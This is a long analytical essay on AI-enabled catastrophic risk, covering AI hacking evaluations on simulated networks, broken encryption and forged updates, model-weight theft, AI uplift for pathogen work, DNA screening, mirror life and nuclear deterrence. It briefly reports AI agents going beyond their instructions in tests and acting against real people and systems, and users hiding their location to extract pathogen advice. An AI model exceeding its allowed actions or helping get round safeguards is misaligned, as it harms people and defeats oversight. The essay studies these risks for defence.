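A downloadable model therefore completed the attack about three and a half months after the first model did. Kimi K3 was still well behind the most capable American models, which completed 28.5 steps on average in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Those models used about 20 of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome to take full control of the program, while Kimi K3 did so with none. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

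The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network because its designers built in a route to the goal, nobody defends it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but competent defenders might prevent further attempts after the first failure.

### How quickly the models are improving

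AISI also gives models shorter hacking tasks and compares their success with the time a human expert needs. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would multiply by 2.8 at the older rate and by almost six at the newer one.

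Even the newer rate soon looked too slow. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the thirtyfold increase from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. By May 2026, about eight months later, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at the six longest tasks, all of which would take an expert about eight hours or more.

Six tasks are too few to establish a new trend, and experts have timed themselves on only some of them. AISI says it does not know whether the latest models' results are an isolated jump. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

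### A network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no route to the goal deliberately built in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes do not prove that a model is infallible, since one with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

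*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Other reports give just over five hours and about $50, probably for one unusually fast run. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

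AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. This argument is persuasive for unmonitored networks, but the test provides little evidence either way about well-monitored ones. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks downloadable models could have similar abilities in 2027.

In 2026, AI agents also went beyond their instructions during tests at several organisations, and in AISI's case they acted against real people and systems (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

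### What broken encryption would add

A hacker with capable AI can already steal files, deceive staff and take over computers. Breaking public-key encryption and signatures would extend each of these abilities.

| Goal | What hacking already allows | What a break would add |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Copying files from a hacked computer | Reading recorded messages, including ones their owners have since deleted |
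| Pose as a trusted server | Setting up a lookalike website | Passing the browser's identity check under the real name |
| Install hostile software | Exploiting a flaw in each target | Sending an update that every device trusting the key will accept |

For many targets, an attacker can get in through either AI hacking or forged digital signatures, and needs only one to work. If AI gives an attacker a 60 per cent chance of getting into an ordinary company, and forged signatures give an independent 60 per cent chance, then having both gives an 84 per cent chance, only 24 points more than AI alone. At a weapons laboratory where AI alone has only a 2 per cent chance, the same forgery would raise it to about 61 per cent. Breaking encryption therefore helps an attacker most against organisations that have already fixed their ordinary weaknesses.

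Reading recorded traffic also helps spies because it leaves no trace on the victim's computers. Code-breaking and AI do compound here, because AI makes it possible to use all the decrypted text. If an agency decrypted a million messages a day and each took a minute to read, it would need more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model could translate and sort the messages at far lower cost.

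Alnabulsiyyah and Aldawsari, in *Cybersecurity in the Era of Quantum Computing and Advanced AI*, describe another combination, in which an attacker uses AI to get into an organisation, copies its encrypted databases and waits for a quantum computer to decrypt them. This would often fail, because organisations usually encrypt databases with symmetric methods such as AES. It would work only if the attacker had also copied the AES key, protected by RSA or a similar method.

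### Forged software updates

Alnabulsiyyah and Aldawsari also warn of malicious updates that appear legitimate. Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, spread on a small scale by posing as a Windows update. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old cryptographic method, to make their software look as if it came from Microsoft. Cryptographers had shown in 2004 that MD5 was weak.

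An attacker who can forge the signature on a software update still has to get the update to the device. Suppose AI raises the chance of delivering it from 1 to 50 per cent, and forging the signature raises the chance that the device accepts it from 1 to 90 per cent. The chance of success is then 0.5 per cent with AI alone, 0.9 per cent with forgery alone and 45 per cent with both.

But a hacker may not need to break the signature. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted their code into a company's software before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers received the altered software with a genuine signature. If AI gave hackers a 20 per cent chance of hijacking the signing process in this way, hackers using AI alone would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Breaking the signature would then make success 4.5 times as likely, instead of 90 times. How much a break adds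 therefore depends on how well suppliers protect their signing systems.

Forged updates could also make many organisations fail at once. If attackers have an independent 10 per cent chance of getting into each of 1,000 electricity companies, they will get into about 100, and almost certainly fewer than 150. If all 1,000 companies accept updates from one supplier, and the attackers have a 10 per cent chance of forging its signature and delivering the update, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. The average loss is the same, but if the forged update succeeds, no company will be able to help its neighbours.

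A bad update can spread quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally distributed one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and most were working again within about a week, but an attacker would try to make the damage harder to undo.

Broken signatures could do the most harm during recovery from an attack. Owners normally fix hacked equipment by sending it a signed update, but an attacker who can forge the signature can break in the same way after every repair. Technicians can still disconnect a device and install software from a trusted copy, but they would have to visit every affected device.

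### Power and payments

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke on 5 December of "potentially catastrophic risks" from rogue actors using AI. Her examples included attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography behind the world economy, according to CBS News. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

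A long power failure could kill many people, because pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and fuel supplies all need electricity. To cause one, hackers generally have to get from a company's office network to the separate systems that control its equipment. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial systems of this kind. An early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the office part, but a later version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. As in The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network.

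Separate control networks make an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges until its discovery in 2010, spread on removable drives to machines with no internet connection. It carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so its makers did not need to break the signature method.

Engineers can often run equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches manually and restored power within about six hours. This fallback requires enough trained people and equipment with manual controls. It would not help if an attack destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

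How long an outage lasts may matter more than how quickly an attacker gets in. If attackers keep coming back, the share of time that a system spends out of action is:

repair time ÷ (repair time + working time before the next successful attack)

If the system runs for 30 days between attacks and takes three days to repair, it is down 9 per cent of the time. If repairs take 90 days, it is down 75 per cent. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, claims that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in the problem, and power usually returns long before a utility has finished cleaning up its computers. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that criminals are attacking backup systems more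 precisely than before, which lengthens repairs.

If banks could no longer tell genuine payment instructions from forged ones, they would probably stop processing payments until they could, and shops and employers would soon run short of cash. Banks can limit the damage by reversing forged payments and checking large ones by phone. Many also protect cash-machine PINs with symmetric encryption, which would still work if RSA were broken.

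Trade can continue for some time without banks. A dispute closed most Irish banks for about six months in 1970, and people carried on by accepting one another's cheques, which nobody could cash until the banks reopened. But they often knew the people whose cheques they accepted, and a modern supermarket chain could not rely on that. A payment failure would be most dangerous during a power failure, when suppliers needed to buy fuel and replacement parts urgently.

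### Theft of AI models

A trained AI model consists of files of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the files and enough computer chips can run it. Security assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that a capable government might already be able to steal these files by ordinary hacking.

The size of a model's files offers some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If its owner limits the traffic leaving the computers that store it to one megabyte a second, copying the model takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, it takes less than six hours.

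Broken encryption could get round this limit. A spy who recorded a company's transfer of a model between data centres could later decrypt the recording without ever entering the company's network. Post-quantum key agreement would protect only future transfers, but existing recordings lose value quickly because AI models become outdated within a year or two.

Stealing an AI model mainly gives someone dangerous abilities earlier and without the safeguards. The theft is not a catastrophe in itself, and the harm depends on how far the model is ahead of those that anyone can download and on what the thief does with it. A government that stole the strongest hacking model could use it to steal the next one.

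### Checks on AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI would need to know whether the others were complying. Britain says it will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global agreement on AI, but it has not explained how anyone would check compliance.

Researchers have proposed building the checks into AI chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. In related proposals, each chip would use a secret key to sign a report of its work, so inspectors could check it remotely.

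A government that could forge the signatures could run a forbidden training project and send inspectors false reports that passed every test. An honest government accused of cheating could not clear itself with its chips' reports, since its rivals could say it had forged them. Mistrust might end the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

This link is weak for now because there is no such agreement to break. The designers of a future agreement could use post-quantum signatures from the start, including a type based on hash functions rather than lattices. The fingerprints also rely on hash functions, which quantum computers threaten far less than RSA. Inspectors could also use evidence that needs no cryptography, such as visits, tamper-proof seals and measurements of a data centre's electricity use. Chips already in use are harder to secure if their keys are permanent, but data centres replace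 chips much more often than power companies replace their equipment.

### AI on the defending side

If an organisation uses AI to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do, and repairs every flaw it finds, the only ones left are those that the AI misses or finds inconsistently. A typical takeover of Zero Energy cost $168, so a company could afford to rehearse an attack on its own network every month. AISI says defenders using recent models have already reported significant advances in finding flaws.

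Repairing these flaws is the difficult part. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, yet Verizon found that repairs were getting slower. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and technicians fix them no faster, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows. AI can write many of the fixes, but people still need to test them before installing them on, say, a hospital's ventilators. The NCSC wants organisations to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is building an AI-powered system to help defend the country, but it may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

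A more lasting remedy is to prove that software is free of certain flaws. Programmers write down exactly what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it always does. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines. Building and proving it took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a system of 50 million lines would take about 115,000 person-years, so almost nobody attempts it.

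AI could change this by writing the proof, which is the slow part. If AI cut the work a thousandfold, the larger system would take 115 person-years, which a big company could easily manage. The AI would not have to be reliable, since the checking program rejects any proof with a gap. OpenAI's computer-checked work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that models can already produce long proofs, although a proof about a large, changing program is a different task.

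Proofs cannot stop an employee from giving away a password, and they cover only what the programmers thought to specify. They also would not help if a signature method failed, because even a correct program would accept a forgery that passed the signature check. Broken signatures could therefore defeat one of the best defences AI might offer, unless the software's owner had moved to a post-quantum method.

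### Whether a cyberattack alone could be existential

No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of a pandemic. To cause a global catastrophe, attackers would have to keep essential services down in many countries for weeks or months, despite manual controls, repairs and differences in equipment between countries. The most plausible way to do this is with a forged update from a supplier that most of those countries share, followed by repeated attacks on the repairs.

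Few attackers would want to cause a worldwide collapse. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Of the groups whose activity Google tracked in 2025, 41 per cent were after money and 16 per cent were spying. Criminals need working banks, and a collapse would hurt most governments too. But as hacking gets easier, it could come within reach of the rare group that wants mass destruction, or an attack could spread much further than its makers intended.

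Extinction is much less plausible. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and many grow their own food. A cyberattack leaves farmland, tools, books and most skilled people intact, so survivors could rebuild. A cyberattack could contribute to extinction by helping someone use another technology, such as an engineered pathogen, or by interfering with nuclear communications. An AI system beyond human control could also keep attacking during the recovery, but then the main danger would be the loss of control.

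The other kind of existential catastrophe is a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A government that could read its opponents' messages and install software on their devices would be very hard to organise against. To rule permanently, it would have to keep that advantage, but its opponents could switch to new encryption, meet in person or use devices it did not control. Broken encryption could help such a government take power, but to keep power it would also need police, soldiers and control over the country's equipment suppliers.

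## AI and engineered pathogens

Unlike a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen would kill people directly. If it were contagious, it could also spread without further help from the attacker, because it would copy itself in every person it infected. A small group that made a tiny amount could therefore cause harm worldwide, which is why many researchers consider pathogen engineering one of the most dangerous technologies to combine with AI.

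An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen has nothing more to do after the first case. If each infected person infects two others five days later, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, after 50 days, about a million in the twentieth, after 100 days, and about a billion in the thirtieth, after five months. Real epidemics slow down well before that because people become immune or avoid one another.

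*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models how to enhance pathogens or toxins. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

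An attack has five broad stages, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

| Stage | How AI might help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Explaining published science | Few people want to cause mass death |
| Design | Proposing new genetic sequences | Most designs fail, and testing them is hard |
| Acquisition | Little evidence of help so far | Suppliers' checks on orders and customers |
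| Production | Troubleshooting and running automated equipment | Hands-on skill and facilities |
| Release | Little evidence either way | Surveillance and medical defences can limit the spread |

### Advisers and designers

Two kinds of AI are relevant to engineered pathogens. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT give advice in words. Biological design models are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures and generate new ones.

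The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, suggests that language models could let more people attempt dangerous work, while biological design models could increase what skilled people can achieve. Design models would be of little use to a beginner who could not build or test the new sequences they generate.

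The distinction is becoming less clear because a language model can operate other software. If it could run a design model and explain the results, less skilled people might be able to use both. The experts at the meeting recommended testing such tools together.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on a set of separate tasks that together resembled producing a virus. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

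Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be chance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an article from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

Hong and colleagues got a more informative estimate by pooling all the tasks in a statistical model. In this estimate, AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut people's chances of success by about a quarter or more than doubled them, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

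The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had also expected higher rates, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

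A real project would be harder in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one process. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks and use a newer model.

### Good test scores, bad advice

AI had seemed much more helpful in written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered biology questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, and nearly 90 per cent of them said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

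The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a test of 322 troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. Experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices evidently did not use the models well, perhaps because they did not know what to ask or could not recognise a wrong answer.

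*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, 2026) re-examined the notebooks and model conversations of participants in a laboratory study. One task began with a planning decision that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having decided correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

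The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the manual part from 21 to 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The 41 per cent may overestimate how well everyone else would have done with a correct plan, because people who plan well may also be more careful at the bench. Better advice also does not guarantee better results in the lab. There seems to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models, so nobody knows how much the 1.4-fold estimate understates their help.

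### What developers report about experts

AI companies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help. Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones.

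Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than that the models do help, and is consistent with the trial's result.

Anthropic was more definite about skilled users in June 2026. In the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

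An expert team may well gain more from AI than a beginner, because it already has equipment and practical skill and can spot bad advice. This is hard to measure. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at inventing something new is harder to define than success at following a known procedure. Until someone runs trials with expert teams, the public has to rely mostly on AI developers' own assessments.

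As with hacking, a company's safeguards offer little protection once people can download the model.

### Genomes written by AI

According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, announced in August 2026 that AI models for biological design had helped to compose complete, functional genomes. Of about 300 designs, 16 became viruses that could infect and kill bacteria.

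RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) stresses that these viruses do not infect people, but the podcast still calls the result a "warning sign". The research could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The design model's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

A success rate of about one in 20 is impressive for whole genomes, and a laboratory can find the working ones by testing them on a dish of bacteria. Someone designing a human pathogen would have no such test, because nobody can measure how a new disease spreads between people without exposing people to it. Models also have far less data to learn from on how diseases spread than on which sequences exist. The experiment therefore shows that AI can design a simple virus that works, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could design one that could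 cause a pandemic.

Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that this leaves time to build several layers of defence before the abilities become "undeniably advanced". Quite a few scientists, however, think existing measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

### Hands-on skill, materials and robots

Sceptics argue that the main difficulty is acquiring practical skill, not finding written instructions. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Much of this knowledge has never been written down, so a language model cannot have been trained on it.

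History gives this argument some support. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, the researchers argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, and that a person without those skills can practise or recruit someone who has them.

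Each side can find support in the trial. Experts had expected beginners to struggle to keep laboratory cells alive, but 55 per cent managed it without AI and 69 per cent with it. Very few people completed the other core tasks, but even in 2025, five novices completed all three without AI. The need for hands-on skill reduces the number of people who could succeed, but it is a poor final safeguard because one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

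Automated laboratories could weaken it further. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described an early example, Coscientist, which used a language model to plan chemical reactions and run them on robotic equipment. Some companies operate "cloud labs", where customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the work.

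A robot that handles liquids reliably removes the difficulty that Olvera describes. Automation and AI can therefore amplify each other's effects, as in the earlier example where laboratory equipment made little difference until AI had eased the other steps. Cheap, repeated experiments would also make design models more dangerous, because most designs fail and someone has to test many to find the few that work.

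However, today's automated laboratories are expensive, handle a limited range of tasks, and need staff to supply and repair them. The operator of a cloud lab can also check its customers and refuse suspicious work, which is impossible with an experiment in someone's garage. For now, automation probably helps governments and well-funded organisations more than lone attackers. The US government already treats laboratory automation as sensitive. A rule the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would bar Americans from certain investments in foreign biotechnology, including laboratory automation and cloud labs, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*.

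### Checking DNA orders

An attacker with a design on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop dangerous projects.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works in the industry, describes how DNA suppliers usually screen orders. A supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. He complains that this screening is largely voluntary, and that a company that skips it may take customers from one that does it.

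As with chemical watch-lists, these checks can miss a dangerous AI design that resembles nothing in the database. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers tested screening software on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and some of the tools missed many of them. After an update, the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team used computers to judge which versions were likely to work and did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many of those the tools still missed would have been dangerous.

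Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

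Congress had not acted when the White House issued its own policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
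- Suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual units of DNA, with software that NIST has tested.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its greatest weakness is that it does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers can legally keep selling without any checks.

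Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy but listed other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do its part.

American rules also do not apply abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That could work for large exporters, but a small supplier with no American customers would have little reason to comply.

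Governments can also restrict the research itself. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for certain high-risk experiments and set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy did not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

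If prevention fails, the harm depends heavily on how soon people notice the outbreak. In the earlier example, there are about 1,000 new cases in the round at day 50 and a million at day 100. Suppose protective measures reduce the number of people each case infects from two to 0.9. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. There will be about 9,000 more cases if the measures start at day 50, and about nine million if they start at day 100.

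Detection is difficult because false alarms can far outnumber attacks. If a network tests 600 air samples a day and wrongly raises the alarm once in 10,000 tests, it will produce about 22 false alarms a year. The Federation of American Scientists reports that harmless natural microbes often triggered BioWatch, the American government's programme for monitoring the air in cities, and officials lost trust in its warnings. Testing sewage and hospital patients can help, but only after people have become infected.

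Vaccines take longer. The first covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. An international effort aims to develop future vaccines within 100 days, and AI may help to design them. But factories would still have to make billions of doses, and clinics would have to give them to people.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that vaccines could keep up with an attacker who used AI to keep generating new variants, in an argument quoted in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*. His argument assumes that AI could produce many variants that work, which nobody has shown for human pathogens, but it is a good reason to invest in defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen. The protective equipment and ultraviolet lights that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend would work against many airborne diseases, including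 natural ones.

Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparations because screening is only one tool among many. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping people make weapons. Because OpenAI and Anthropic also make the models the lab will be concerned with, their funding could make it harder for the lab to criticise them.

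### Mass death and extinction

An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without threatening human survival. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European societies recovered.

To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. If a disease infected 90 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people and killed 90 per cent of those infected, about 1.6 billion people would survive. Even if both figures were 99.9 per cent, about 16 million would survive. Some people live on remote islands or at isolated research stations, some would probably be naturally resistant, and governments would close borders once they understood the danger.

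Natural diseases are also limited in how many people they can kill. One that kills nearly everyone quickly has less opportunity to spread, and people take stronger precautions against it. Someone designing a disease might try to overcome these limits, but they would need a great deal of knowledge about human biology that nobody yet has, and they could not safely test the result. Few groups would want to try, since the disease would kill their own members and families.

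Permanent collapse is more plausible than direct extinction. A pandemic that killed most of the people who run power stations, farms and hospitals could cause many more deaths, especially if it came with a war or if attackers released several pathogens. Esvelt asks his colleagues not to claim with confidence that "nothing biological could bring down civilization". He is right that such confidence is unjustified, but even if a pathogen could bring down civilisation, the survivors might be able to rebuild it.

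### Mirror life

Mirror life could be worse than any pandemic. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. No such organism exists, and natural evolution is extremely unlikely to produce one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in *Science* against making it. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise or break down mirror versions of those molecules. The viruses that normally infect bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat them, would have the same difficulty. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and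 plants.

A pandemic passes from person to person, so isolation can protect people from it. Isolation would offer much less protection against mirror life, which could live in the environment, infect crops and livestock as well as people, and might never go away. Mirror life could therefore lead to human extinction more directly than an ordinary disease, though it is much harder to create.

The danger is still theoretical. Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness, though the scientists did not think this would reliably stop them. Some antibiotics might work in patients, but doctors could not treat whole ecosystems with them. Researchers also cannot test the worst predictions without making the organism they want to prevent.

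The scientists thought creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require major investment and several technical advances. AI could shorten that time by helping researchers design the many parts of a working cell, and automated laboratories could help make and test those parts. There is no public evidence that AI has yet brought a complete mirror organism much closer.

Mirror organisms should be easier to prevent than ordinary pathogens, because there are no natural samples to steal and almost nobody has a good reason to build one. Researchers can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without making anything that reproduces. Governments and funders could therefore prohibit work on whole mirror organisms with little loss to medicine, while building one is still too difficult for a small group.

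## AI, new sensors and nuclear weapons

Nine countries together own about 12,000 nuclear weapons, and AI could make them more likely to fire these weapons. This is a greater danger than AI helping newcomers build a bomb, because AI cannot supply the nuclear material they would need.

### Second-strike deterrence

A country that could destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might be tempted to try, especially in a crisis. The attack would be suicidal if enough of those weapons survived to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a second-strike capability. When both sides have it, neither gains by firing first or has to rush a decision to launch.

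Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons. An enemy knows where missile silos are, but has to search for missiles on trucks and submarines. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, each able to destroy dozens of cities. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of sinking each one, its chance of sinking all five is only 59 per cent.

The chances of sinking each submarine may not be independent, however, because a method that finds one will probably find others. If the chances are independent and each is 60 per cent, the attacker will sink all five submarines about 8 per cent of the time. If instead a new sensor has a 60 per cent chance of exposing the whole fleet at once, the chance of sinking all five is 60 per cent.

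Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if nobody is able to carry one out. A government that doubts its weapons would survive may build more of them, let local commanders fire without its approval, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. The last two make an accidental war more likely.

### Minutes to judge a warning

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Officers have to check the warning and reach the president, who may then have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

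American warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. A system that recognised a false alarm two minutes sooner would give the president more time to think. But if AI also speeds up the fighting, leaders may have to make more decisions in the time they gain.

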